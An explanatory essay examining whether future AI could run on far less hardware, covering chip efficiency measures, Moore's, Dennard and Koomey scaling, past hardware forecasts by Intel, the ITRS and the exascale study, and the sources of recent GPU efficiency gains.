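# Could future AI run on far less hardware? Why computing trends do not settle the question

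## What would it mean for AI to run on far less hardware?

AI systems such as chatbots run on specialised computer chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Developers use the chips first to train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers using large amounts of data, and then to run the finished model for its users. Both jobs consist almost entirely of arithmetic. Some forecasters assume that a machine small enough to fit on a desk will one day do the arithmetic that takes a building full of chips today. They expect ordinary chips to keep improving, quantum computers to arrive, or some other machine to turn out to be far more efficient.

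"Less hardware" can mean fewer chips, less energy, less money, or less computation for the same ability. These four often fall together, but one can fall while another rises.

### One chip, four measures

The usual unit of AI arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one multiplication or addition of two numbers. The hardware a FLOP needs depends on its precision, the number of bits that store each number. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits and a 16-bit number about three. Neural networks work well with low-precision numbers, which need much smaller circuits. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that a bare 4-bit multiplier takes about 300 transistors and a 16-bit one about 4,800, because the transistor count of the simplest design grows with the square of the number of bits.

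The H100, a GPU from the American chip designer NVIDIA, is a convenient reference point. It performs 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second, or about 10^15. NVIDIA's datasheet lists twice that speed, but with a footnote that the figure assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The chip draws up to 700 watts. A watt is one joule per second, so dividing speed by power gives about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The same chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers and about fifteen times slower with 64-bit numbers, so an efficiency figure means little without a stated precision.

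Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s would finish a job of that size in 11.6 days at their full rated speed, though chips in real training runs fall well short of that speed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives a rental price of $2.35 per chip-hour on one-year contracts in March 2026. The table shows the four measures for this job and four variations on it.

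| Case | Chips needed to finish in 11.6 days | Energy used by the chips | Rent | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1.9 GWh | $6.5 million | 10^25 FLOP |
| Rent at the October 2025 price, $1.70 | 10,000 | 1.9 GWh | $4.7 million | 10^25 FLOP |
| Chips run at half speed and lower voltage | 20,000 | 1.0 GWh | $13.1 million | 10^25 FLOP |
| 8-bit numbers replace 16-bit ones | 5,000 | 1.0 GWh | $3.3 million | 10^25 FLOP |
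| Better software halves the computation | 5,000 | 1.0 GWh | $3.3 million | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The measures diverge only in the half-speed row, where energy halves but the chip count and the rent double. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, describes this trade-off. Two units at half rate do the work of one at full rate on less power, because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. The row assumes that the voltage drops by 30 percent and that energy is proportional to the square of the voltage (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). A real H100 would save less, because some of its power does not scale with the square of the voltage.

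Cost can also change while the hardware stays the same. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the rent of an H100 rose by 38 percent because demand had outrun supply. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius then raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, starting 1 October 2026. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the 1.9 GWh of electricity in the first row costs about $190,000, or only 3 percent of the rent. A chip that used half the energy but rented for the same price would therefore barely change the cost of the job, though it would matter a great deal to a company that cannot get more power from the grid.

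The last two rows differ only in computation, where it is easy to count a saving twice. Lower precision keeps the number of operations the same but reduces the resources each one needs. Better software reduces the number of operations, and would do so on any chip. This second kind of saving is usually called algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a given level of AI performance requires. It can be large. Horowitz and colleagues, writing about chips in general, judged that reformulating a problem could cut the power needed to solve it by orders of magnitude (factors of ten), more than any other method they considered.

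Chip counts also mislead because newer chips are bigger. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its newer Rubin GPUs at 160 × 10^18 16-bit FLOP per second, which is four times the H100's speed per chip. Matching that would take 160,000 H100s, and those chips alone would draw 112 megawatts. The Rubin site therefore needs a quarter as many chips, but its energy use falls by less than that. For a fourfold energy saving, the H100 site would have to draw 400 megawatts in total, including its servers, network and cooling. The same Rubin site reaches 1,400 × 10^18 FLOP per second when it trains with 4-bit numbers, nearly nine times its 16-bit speed. Comparing Rubin's 4-bit speed with the H100's 16-bit speed would suggest a 35-fold gain per chip, but most of that gain comes from the lower precision.

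### Training a model and running it

A developer trains a given model once, on many chips that must exchange data constantly. Running the model is a separate job for every request, so the total work grows with the number of users. A machine may be much better at one of these jobs than the other. SemiAnalysis reports that some large models run best on NVIDIA's newest rack-sized systems, but that the older H100 can still offer the best training performance for the price. NVIDIA says that its Rubin system needs a quarter as many chips as the preceding B200 to train one model, and produces ten times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per megawatt when running another. We can't tell from these figures which job gained more, because the first counts chips and the second counts energy.

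The effects of hardware and software are also hard to separate in figures for running models. Using SemiAnalysis benchmarks from April 2026, NVIDIA puts the cost of running one open model at $0.09 per million tokens on the H100 and $0.02 on the B200, and presents the B200 as about 4.5 times cheaper to use. But the two chips ran different software, and the B200 served each user more slowly (55 tokens per second against 66). Some of the 4.5-fold difference may come from the software and some from the slower service.

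Users care about the price of a given ability, which has fallen fast. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. That price covers chips, energy, software and the seller's margin. The industry did not use less hardware as a result. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that demand for computation has grown faster than the energy efficiency of chips, so total energy use has risen. "Far less hardware" therefore has to mean far less per task, unless a forecaster also has a reason to think people will stop finding new tasks.

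### Transistors, Moore's law and Dennard scaling

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others. Nearly all present chips use CMOS, which pairs two opposite types of transistor so that one blocks the current whenever the circuit is at rest. Most of the energy goes into switching, which charges and discharges a small capacitance. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame give the heat from one full cycle as C × V², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy by a factor of four.

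Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It began as a claim about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, wrote that components were cheapest when a chip held about 50 of them. That number had been doubling every year, and he projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The law does not cover speed or energy. If each transistor kept giving off the same heat, packing more of them onto a chip would eventually melt it. For this reason, Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) treats a second regularity, Dennard scaling, as a precondition for Moore's law.

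That regularity comes from Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974) showed how to shrink a transistor without changing the electric field inside it. The method divides every dimension and voltage by the same factor, and multiplies the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct by that factor. Capacitance then falls and switching speed rises by the same factor, while heat per unit of area stays constant. The group built transistors at a fifth of the usual size, and their measured behaviour matched that of the large ones once voltage and current were rescaled.

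The table below applies the rule to a halving of all dimensions. Its last column shows the same shrink with the voltage held fixed.

| Quantity | Voltage halves too | Voltage stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per unit of area | 4 times | 4 times |
| Capacitance of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Energy per switch (C × V²) | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Switching speed | 2 times | 2 times |
| Heat per unit of area | unchanged | 4 times |

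Halving the size of transistors allows eight times as much computation for the same power if voltage falls with size. If voltage stays fixed, it allows only twice as much, and the chip must shed four times the heat or run more slowly.

Voltage did stop falling, for a reason already present in the 1974 paper. A transistor that is "off" still leaks a little current, and the leakage rises exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. The steepness of that rise depends on temperature, and shrinking the transistor does not change it. Horowitz and colleagues found in 2005 that supply voltages had fallen slowly, if at all, since the generation of chips with 130-nanometre features. Dennard scaling faded over several generations, so accounts of when it ended range from about 2000 to the middle of that decade. Moore's law continued after Dennard scaling ended, but clock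 speeds stalled.

### Koomey's law

Koomey's law is the observation that the energy efficiency of computing, measured in computations per joule, doubles at a regular interval. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, estimated that the interval had been about a year and a half for more than six decades, starting with the first electronic computers. Koomey (2016), in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, explained that the original work had not examined the years after 2000 in detail. When he went back to the same data, he found that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years, which he connected with the end of Dennard scaling. Ho and colleagues use 2.7 years for the period since 2000 and cite about the same figure for GPUs alone.

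The difference between doubling times of 1.5 and 2.7 years compounds. Over ten years, the faster rate multiplies efficiency by about 100 and the slower one by about 13. Over twenty years, the factors are roughly 10,000 and 170.

Both rates describe computers running at peak output. In the trade magazine Electronic Design, Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chip maker AMD reported that efficiency in typical use kept improving much faster, doubling about every 1.7 years in AMD's notebook products from 2008 to 2016. Most of that gain came from using less power while idle. Lower idle power helps a laptop, which runs at its peak perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the time, but does little for an AI data centre whose owner tries to keep every chip busy.

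### Qubits and "quantum-like" machines

A quantum computer works with qubits instead of bits. A bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a weighted combination of both, and a group of qubits can be in a combination of all their joint values at once. Reading the qubits out yields only one of those values, so a quantum algorithm has to make wrong answers cancel and right ones likely. This takes far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer for some problems, but it offers no advantage for many others. The physical qubits in the hardware are fragile and make errors far more often than transistors do. Engineers use error correction, which spreads the information of one dependable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and checks them repeatedly for faults. The number of physical qubits in a machine is therefore a poor guide to the size of the calculation it can finish.

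People loosely use "quantum-like" for any machine they expect to save several orders of magnitude. The term covers chips that compute with light, analogue chips that do arithmetic inside their memory, superconducting circuits, and reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and recovers most of the energy used in switching. Avoiding erasure matters because every erased bit must give off a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit. These technologies have little to do with each other, so a breakthrough in one is not evidence for the others. None of them needs qubits. Their main potential benefit is that each operation would take fewer resources, whereas a quantum algorithm could solve particular problems in fewer operations.

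### A trend held, so it will continue

Many forecasts of AI on far less hardware are based on the argument that a trend will continue because it has held for decades, and that if it stops, a new technology will take over.

The first part has a respectable record over short horizons. Moore expected his annual doubling to hold for at least ten years, which it did, and called the longer term "a bit more uncertain". The record for energy is more mixed. In 2009 Koomey, Berard and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* that there was "every reason to believe" that performance and efficiency would keep improving at the same pace for another five to ten years. Koomey's later analysis showed that efficiency gains at full output had slowed almost a decade before the paper appeared. But their conclusion that mobile devices would keep getting smaller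 and using less power held up well, because designers reduced idle power, which the trend line did not measure.

The second part has a precedent too. In the late 1970s most large chips used an older transistor technology, nMOS, and some eventually gave off more than 10 watts, a serious problem at the time. The industry switched to CMOS. According to Horowitz and colleagues, a similar processor built in CMOS used about a tenth of the power. Engineers had invented CMOS in 1963, so it was about twenty years old when the industry needed it. When voltage scaling stopped after 2000, no comparable replacement was ready. Chip makers stayed with CMOS, put several processor cores on each chip, and accepted the slower doubling.

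## How have earlier forecasts of computing hardware turned out?

The end of voltage scaling surprised people who knew the technology far better than most forecasters do. Three groups of them published figures for specific years that have now passed. Intel predicted its own processors, the semiconductor industry published a joint fifteen-year roadmap of expected progress, and a study group working for the US military designed a supercomputer for seven years in the future. Some of their figures were far too high and others far too low.

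### Intel's processors of 2000 and 2010

In 1989 Patrick Gelsinger and colleagues at Intel extrapolated from twenty years of data to forecast the microprocessor of 2000. They predicted that it would have 50 million transistors on a chip one inch square, run at more than 250 megahertz (million clock cycles per second) and execute more than 750 million instructions per second. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) admitted that this forecast had been too cautious and predicted that a 2010 microprocessor would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 gigahertz (GHz, billion cycles per second) and perform over a trillion operations per second. The table compares both forecasts with Intel desktop chips from 2000 and 2010.

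| | Forecast for 2000 | Pentium 4, November 2000 | Forecast for 2010 | Core i7-980X, March 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors | 50 million | 42 million | 1 billion | 1.17 billion |
| Clock speed | over 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz | 20–30 GHz | 3.3 GHz |
| Operations per second | over 0.75 billion | several billion at peak | over 1 trillion | 0.16 trillion (32-bit FLOP) |

Both forecasts came within 20 percent of the real chips' transistor counts. The first forecast's clock speed was six times too low, and the second's was six to nine times too high.

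Gelsinger's account of the years in between helps explain the first miss. Clock speeds levelled off in the mid-1980s and rose again only when chips moved from nMOS transistors to CMOS, after which speeds almost doubled every two years. The 1989 forecast therefore drew on data that ended in a lull. Over the following decade, the clock speeds of Intel's leading chips rose 50-fold. Gelsinger attributed a factor of about 13 to better manufacturing, which made transistors smaller and faster, and a factor of 4 to new processor designs.

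The second forecast was more careful than a straight extrapolation. Five more doublings from 1.5 GHz would have given 48 GHz, about twice the 20 to 30 GHz it predicted. Intel would have reached roughly the lower end of that range if manufacturing alone had raised clock speeds by another factor of 13.

Gelsinger also calculated how much power Intel's chips would draw through 2008 if transistor counts and clock speeds kept doubling every two years while voltage barely fell. The result was "prohibitively large for any practical application", and he concluded that "business as usual" would not work. He proposed putting several processors on one chip, citing his colleague Fred Pollack's observation that a new processor design took about twice the area of the old one but gave only 1.4 times the performance. Two simple processors in the same area could do nearly twice the work if it could be split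 between them. He also recommended special-purpose circuits and larger on-chip memories.

Intel and its competitors later did these things. So the body of the 2001 paper describes the right approach, but its summary gives a clock speed based on the old one.

A single chip did reach a trillion operations per second at about the time Gelsinger forecast in 2001, but it was a kind of chip he was not forecasting. NVIDIA's GTX 480, a graphics card from March 2010, could perform 1.35 trillion 32-bit FLOP per second, using 480 simple arithmetic units that ran at only 1.4 GHz. A program that had to do its steps one after another ran several times slower in 2010 than the forecast implied, and a graphics card could not speed it up.

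### The roadmap and the clock

Intel's forecasts came from one company, while the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) came from the chip industries of the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, which published a full edition every two years. In *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002), who chaired the 2001 edition's design group, counted more than 800 contributors to that edition. The table shows the clock speeds in three editions, in GHz.

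| Year | 2001 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | – | 73.1 | 12.4 |
| 2022 | – | – | 14.3 |

The 2001 edition started from a clock speed of 1.7 GHz and already included a slowdown in growth. According to the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), clock speeds had been doubling with each generation of chips. Faster transistors contributed a factor of about 1.4, and doing less in each clock cycle contributed the other 1.4. The length of a cycle had fallen, for example, from 32 basic switching delays in one generation to 26 in the next. Cycles could not keep shrinking this way, because a processor needs about 14 to 16 delays to add two 64-bit numbers or fetch data from its nearest memory. The 2001 edition therefore forecast that the shortening would stop within a few years, after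 which clock speeds would rise only as fast as transistors improved.

Power limits stopped the rise in clock speeds sooner. Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (October 2004) reported that Intel had given up plans for a 4 GHz Pentium, when its fastest processor ran at 3.6 GHz. Future gains would come from more on-chip memory and from pairs of slower processors on one chip. The magazine blamed leakage current, which had ended the era of constant heat per unit of chip area. *Exascale Computing* (Kogge, 2009) likewise reported that voltages, and with them clock speeds, levelled off at the 90-nanometre generation, which Intel was producing in 2004.

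The table below shows why this happened so abruptly. It follows one generation of shrinking, in which transistor dimensions fall to 0.7 of their former size and twice as many transistors fit in the same area. A chip's switching power is proportional to the number of transistors, the capacitance of each, the square of the voltage and the clock speed. The figures for past practice come from the ITRS, which reported in 2001 that voltage had been falling to 0.85 of its previous value per generation, instead of the ideal 0.7, while clock speed had been doubling instead of rising by the ideal factor of 1.4.

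| Change per generation | Ideal scaling | Past practice | Voltage fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of transistors | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.49 | × 0.72 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 2 | × 1.4 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1.0 | × 2.0 | × 2.0 |

Designers had therefore been departing from Dennard's rule long before it failed. They could let power density double as long as processors used little power to begin with. By 2000 a Pentium 4 drew about 55 watts, and the 3.8 GHz version at the end of 2004 drew 115, close to what a desktop computer could cool cheaply. Once voltage stopped falling as well, power density would have risen by 40 percent per generation even at a constant clock speed, if every transistor stayed equally busy.

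The 2001 edition's forecasts relied on voltage continuing to fall. In the tables that Kahng presented, the supply voltage of fast processors drops from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.7 in 2007 and 0.4 in 2016. To switch quickly on such a low supply, a transistor also has to turn on at a very low voltage, and the planned turn-on voltage fell from 0.19 volts to 0.003. A transistor with such a low turn-on voltage is hardly ever fully off, and the same tables show leakage rising a thousandfold between 2001 and 2016. Manufacturers would not accept that much leakage, and the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) put the supply voltage at 1.1 volts for 2007 and 0.65 for 2022.

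The 2005 edition, which appeared a year after Intel had given up on 4 GHz, is harder to explain. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) already had the higher voltages, yet it raised the clock forecast for 2007 from 6.7 to 9.3 GHz. Its forecasts for clock speed, voltage and power are also hard to reconcile. Between 2007 and 2020, clock speed rises by a factor of 7.9, voltage falls from 1.1 to 0.7 volts (which divides its square by 2.5), and the power limit rises only from 189 to 198 watts. For all three to hold, the capacitance that a chip switches in each cycle would have had to fall by two-thirds while the number of transistors on it grew about twentyfold.

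Part of the explanation may be that different working groups supplied different rows. The clock figures came from the transistor specialists, who expected switching delay to shrink by 14.7 percent a year, which would allow clock speeds to rise by 17 percent a year. In 2007 the ITRS kept the 17 percent target for transistor speed but cut expected clock growth to about 8 percent a year, so that a chip would stay within 200 watts. The 2011 edition cut expected clock growth again, to 4 percent.

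The 2007 forecast gave a reasonable clock speed for 2007 itself. IBM's POWER6 server chip ran at 4.7 GHz that year, although Intel's desktop chips stayed near 3 GHz. But the predicted growth rate was still far too high. The forecast for 2022 was 14.3 GHz, and the fastest desktop processors that year reached 5.8 GHz in short bursts.

It is unclear whether these numbers should count against the roadmap, because the ITRS was inconsistent about whether it was making forecasts. In 2007 it described its work as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should go if the industry wanted to stay on its historical trends. Its tables marked in red any value that nobody knew how to manufacture, and it warned that reading those values as firm plans would be a serious mistake. But the foreword to the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) states that the document "predicts the main trends"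 over fifteen years, and even the 2007 edition allowed that its targets could guide forecasts where solutions were known.

This is a reasonable defence of the engineers' competence, since they were asking what it would take to continue a trend and they published their doubts. But an outsider who copied the clock speeds into a forecast would have mistaken requirements for expectations. The 2001 edition's figure for 2010 was about 3.5 times the speed of Intel's 3.3 GHz chip of that year, and the 2005 edition's was about 4.6 times. Companies measured themselves against the roadmap, so it could help make its own numbers come true by influencing research spending, though no amount of spending could change how leakage depends on temperature.

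The forecast power limit was also wrong, but too low. The 2007 tables keep the limit for the highest-power processors at 198 watts through 2022, the year NVIDIA introduced the 700-watt H100. The old limit reflected what buyers would pay for cooling, and buyers of AI chips will pay for much more. NVIDIA used the extra power to run more arithmetic units in parallel, and the H100's clock speed stays below 2 GHz.

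### An exaFLOP per second for 20 megawatts

By the time of the 2007 roadmap, nobody planning a supercomputer expected faster clocks to help. That year DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked about twenty engineers and computer scientists whether anyone could build an "exascale" machine by 2015. The group had to find a way to perform 10^18 64-bit FLOP per second (one exaFLOP per second) within 20 megawatts. That was a thousand times the 10^15 FLOP per second that the first computers to reach that speed were about to deliver.

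The power limit was set by budgets. *Frontier* (2023), a paper on the supercomputer that eventually met the target, explains that a large machine cost about $100 million and lasted five years, while a megawatt of power cost about $1 million a year. Above 20 megawatts, the electricity over five years would cost more than the computer. Meeting the limit required 50 billion FLOP per joule.

None of the group's designs came close. The best, which Kogge described in 2009, was designed from scratch and had 166 million simple processor cores in 583 racks. Even on assumptions that he called aggressive, it would have needed 67 megawatts, or 14.9 billion FLOP per joule. Designs closer to existing products would have needed up to 155 megawatts. A machine built from the parts on sale at the time would have used more than 600 megawatts, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2021).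 Kogge expected gradual improvements to existing designs to reach exascale around 2020 at the earliest, and with little memory.

The official target date for an exascale computer began to slip. A December 2009 workshop aimed for 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*. In 2012, AIwire's *An ExaFlop Under 20 Megawatts by 2019* reported that the department had moved its goal to 2019 and was moving it again, to 2022.

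Kirk Cameron of Virginia Tech, AIwire's source for this, doubted that 2022 was possible either. He had co-founded the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency, and had five years of data showing that efficiency had risen sixfold since 2007. If that continued, he estimated, machines would reach 15 billion FLOP per joule around 2020, so one running at an exaFLOP per second would need 66 megawatts. Even this estimate worried him, because much of the past gain had come from the switch to GPUs and he saw nothing similar ahead.

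His colleague and co-founder Wu Feng calculated how much power an exaFLOP per second would need at the efficiency of each year's most efficient machine and of its fastest machine. EnterpriseTech's *Wu Feng Analyzes Green500 Data to Find a Path to Exascale Computing* (2013) reports that the figure fell from between 3,000 and 5,000 megawatts in 2007 to about 500 in 2012. Feng joked that, on the trend up to November 2011, supercomputers would be generating electricity by 2018. With one more year of data, the curves seemed to be levelling off near 450 megawatts, which the article gave as a reason to doubt that even 100 megawatts would ever be possible.

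The table shows what happened next. Titan was the fastest machine on the public list in November 2012, Summit in 2018 and Frontier in 2022.

| Machine | Year | Billion 64-bit FLOP per joule | Megawatts per exaFLOP per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Titan | 2012 | 2.1 | 467 |
| Design from the 2008 study | planned for 2015 | 14.9 | 67 |
| Summit | 2018 | 14.7 | 68 |
| Frontier | 2022 | 52.2 | 19 |

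Efficiency rose 24-fold in the nine and a half years from Titan to Frontier, doubling about every two years. That was somewhat slower than before 2012, but far from a plateau. Feng's curve was misleading because the apparent plateau covered only about one year, and because megawatts per exaFLOP flattens on an ordinary graph even when progress is perfectly steady, since each halving removes less than the one before (4,000, 2,000, 1,000, 500). Cameron's extrapolation was much more accurate than his intuition. Summit came within 2 percent of his extrapolated figure for 2020, two years early.

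Money was part of the reason. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reports that the Department of Energy spent more than $300 million over eight years funding six companies' work on the problem. That programme had barely begun in 2012, so a trend line fitted that year could not reflect its effects.

Kogge and Dally (2022), in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report*, compared Frontier with the study in which both had taken part. They note that a machine 6.7 times the size of Summit would have reached an exaFLOP per second in 2018, using about the same 67 megawatts as their old design. By that measure, the study's date was three years too early for the design and seven years too early for the 20-megawatt goal. The design was also too optimistic about the technology, because it assumed 32-nanometre chips, while Summit's GPUs needed a 12-nanometre process to reach the same efficiency. The design's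 14.9 billion FLOP per second per watt was a peak rate, whereas Summit's 14.7 billion is a benchmark result, so Summit was slightly better than the comparison suggests. The real delay may have been shorter than seven years. The Next Platform's *At Long Last, HPC Officially Breaks The Exascale Barrier* (2022) reported rumours of two Chinese machines above an exaFLOP per second whose owners had not submitted them to the public ranking.

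Much of what the study group predicted was correct. The group expected chips to still use CMOS, clock speeds to stay flat, and performance gains to come from enormous numbers of simple units performing nearly a billion operations at a time. It also expected that designers would stack memory chips and that moving data would take more energy than arithmetic.

The biggest thing the group missed was the GPU. Each core in its design had four arithmetic units, whereas a GPU drives far more with a single instruction. The design therefore needed about 224,000 processor chips and a great deal of power to connect them. Frontier has about 9,500 nodes, each with one conventional processor and four large GPUs. Kogge and Dally add that the group did not foresee the rise of machine learning and its low-precision arithmetic, or that chips drawing 500 watts could be cooled.

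The group had also feared that such a large machine would break down too often to be useful, and this worry persisted after the study. Al Geist, chief technology officer of the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility and a member of several exascale working groups, recalls a prediction, based on 2009 error rates, that an exascale computer might fail before it could finish saving its work. Failures did become more frequent. But Frontier has fast storage in every node, which cut the time needed to save from minutes to seconds, and the problem became manageable, though it did not go away.

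Kogge and Dally consider Frontier a thousandfold advance for programs that mostly do arithmetic, but not for programs that mostly wait for memory. For each FLOP per second, the fastest machines have less than a tenth of the memory they had in 2008, and less than a third of the memory bandwidth.

They then made their own forecast for a machine another thousand times faster in 2036. They expect the energy of a 64-bit operation to fall from about 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to 2 or 3. Performing 10^21 operations per second would then take 2 to 3 gigawatts for the arithmetic alone, which they consider infeasible. They think lower precision and specialised circuits may still make a thousandfold gain possible on particular applications.

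NVIDIA's 100-megawatt Rubin site is already rated above 10^21 FLOP per second when it trains with 4-bit numbers. This does not bring the 64-bit machine that Kogge and Dally ruled out any closer. A forecast that "zettascale" computing would need gigawatts could therefore be right for 64-bit work such as climate modeling but too high by a factor of twenty or more for AI.

### Component, date or route

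Gelsinger's 1989 and 2001 forecasts were nearly right about transistor counts but wrong about clock speed. He assumed clock speed would keep contributing the same share of performance gains, but that share grew soon after the first forecast and disappeared soon after the second. The industry could keep raising transistor counts whether or not clock speeds rose.

The roadmap's clock speed forecasts depended on a planned fall in voltage that did not hold up. The editions that dropped the voltage plan did not immediately revise the clock speeds. An outsider could have noticed the mismatch in 2005 by multiplying four rows of the tables together. The same simple check applies to any forecast that lists several improvements which all draw on the same power supply.

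The exascale study identified the right obstacle and was nearly right about the efficiency of its design, but its date was three to seven years too early. It also expected small cores, and GPUs replaced them, which is a large part of why Frontier used less than a third of the power in the 2008 design. The sceptics of 2012 made the opposite error, because they knew of no route to 20 megawatts and took that as evidence that none would be found.

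Three well-known cases cannot establish a success rate, particularly as people remember the 20 GHz processor because it never came. They do suggest that forecasters should choose carefully which quantity to extrapolate. A forecast of how many operations a chip would perform, or how much energy they would take, could still hold after designers changed how they improved chips, even though that change ruined forecasts of clock speed. But such a forecast was vaguer, because the new approach helped only the programs that suited it, among them neural networks, which suited it unusually well.

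## Where do efficiency gains come from now?

Since Frontier, AI chips have improved much faster than supercomputers, mostly through features that 64-bit programs can't use. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, who helped compare Frontier with the exascale study, has estimated how much each feature contributed. His *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) compares the K20X, a 2012 GPU that ran neural networks at about 4 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which runs them at 4,000 trillion. His talk at the National University of Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), extends the comparison to Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

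| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to Blackwell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer bits per number | 16 times | 32 times |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 times | about 13 times |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 2 times |
| Two pieces of silicon per GPU | – | 2 times |
| Total | 1,000 times | 5,000 times |

Dally did not give the 13 in the last column. It is what remains of the 5,000 after dividing out the other factors.

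These are peak speeds per chip, and newer chips also draw more power. The K20X drew 235 watts, while the H100 draws up to 700 and a Blackwell GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 system draws about 1,200. Per joule, the gains are closer to 340-fold for the H100 and 1,000-fold for the Blackwell GPU.

Blackwell is five times as fast as the H100. Using 4-bit numbers doubles the speed, the second piece of silicon doubles it again, and everything else multiplies it by only about 1.25. If both chips use 8-bit numbers, Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast but uses 1.7 times the power, so it does about 1.5 times as much computation per joule.

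### How much each source has left

Lower precision helped most because a multiplier shrinks with the square of the number of bits. Going from 32 bits to 16 and then 8 therefore gave Dally's factor of 16. Going from 8 bits to 4 only doubled his total, probably because additions and wiring shrink only in proportion to the number of bits.

A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, and NVIDIA needed two techniques to make that enough. Its chips give every group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes 4.5 bits. They also clip rare extreme values, which leaves more of the sixteen available values for the range where most numbers lie. Dally says good clipping makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

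He expects future chips to go well below four bits and does not regard one bit as a strict limit. A long list of numbers in which 90 percent are zero and the rest are one contains only about 0.47 bits of information per number, so a chip could store and move it in compressed form. But the chip would have to unpack the numbers before calculating with them, and each would then need one bit. If speed keeps rising by the same factor that the number of bits falls, as it did in the last step, going from four bits to one would make chips four times as fast.

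The gain from bigger instructions has almost run out. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding one GPU instruction, along with its inputs, takes about 30 picojoules on an older 45-nanometre process. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead was twenty times the energy of the arithmetic. In 2017 NVIDIA added an instruction that multiplies two small matrices, performing 128 operations at once for 110 picojoules plus the same overhead. Counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation, the energy per operation fell from about 16 picojoules to 1.1. NVIDIA markets the circuits that execute these instructions as "tensor cores". As a rough outside check, an older Epoch AI study, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, estimated from limited data that 16-bit tensor cores ran about ten times faster than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Overhead is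 only about 11 percent on current GPUs, so removing all of it would barely help.

Sparsity, or skipping zeros in calculations, might give further gains. NVIDIA's version requires developers to set two of every four weights (the model's internal numbers) to zero and then retrain the model to make up for the loss. Dally's group spent years trying to exploit irregular patterns of zeros, but handling them took too much overhead. A stricter pattern, such as one non-zero weight in four, would double the rated speed again if models still worked well with it.

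Joining two pieces of silicon is easy to repeat, but it saves nothing per operation. Dally himself called it cheating a little.

Lower precision, bigger instructions and sparsity together gave a gain of about 830 times in twelve years. If precision fell to one bit, instruction overhead vanished and sparsity doubled once more, they would give a further gain of roughly nine times, or about three doublings. This fits Dally's view that the easy steps are over but there is room for "a bunch of doublings". The estimate leaves out anything not yet invented, which is the mistake the exascale sceptics made in 2012.

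### Smaller transistors in 2026

Dally attributes a threefold gain in performance per watt over twelve years to smaller transistors, or about 10 percent a year. The names of the manufacturing processes went from 28 nanometres to 4, which overstates the shrinkage because the names no longer correspond to any real dimension. The spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three.

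The manufacturers' figures are a little better. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, says its N2 process uses 25 to 30 percent less power than the preceding N3E at the same speed. N3E used about a third less than N5. Together, these savings let a circuit do 2.0 to 2.2 times as much computation per joule as it did in N5. N5 entered volume production in 2020 and N2 in late 2025, so the gain is 13 to 15 percent a year. Whole chips usually gain less than the circuits used in such comparisons.

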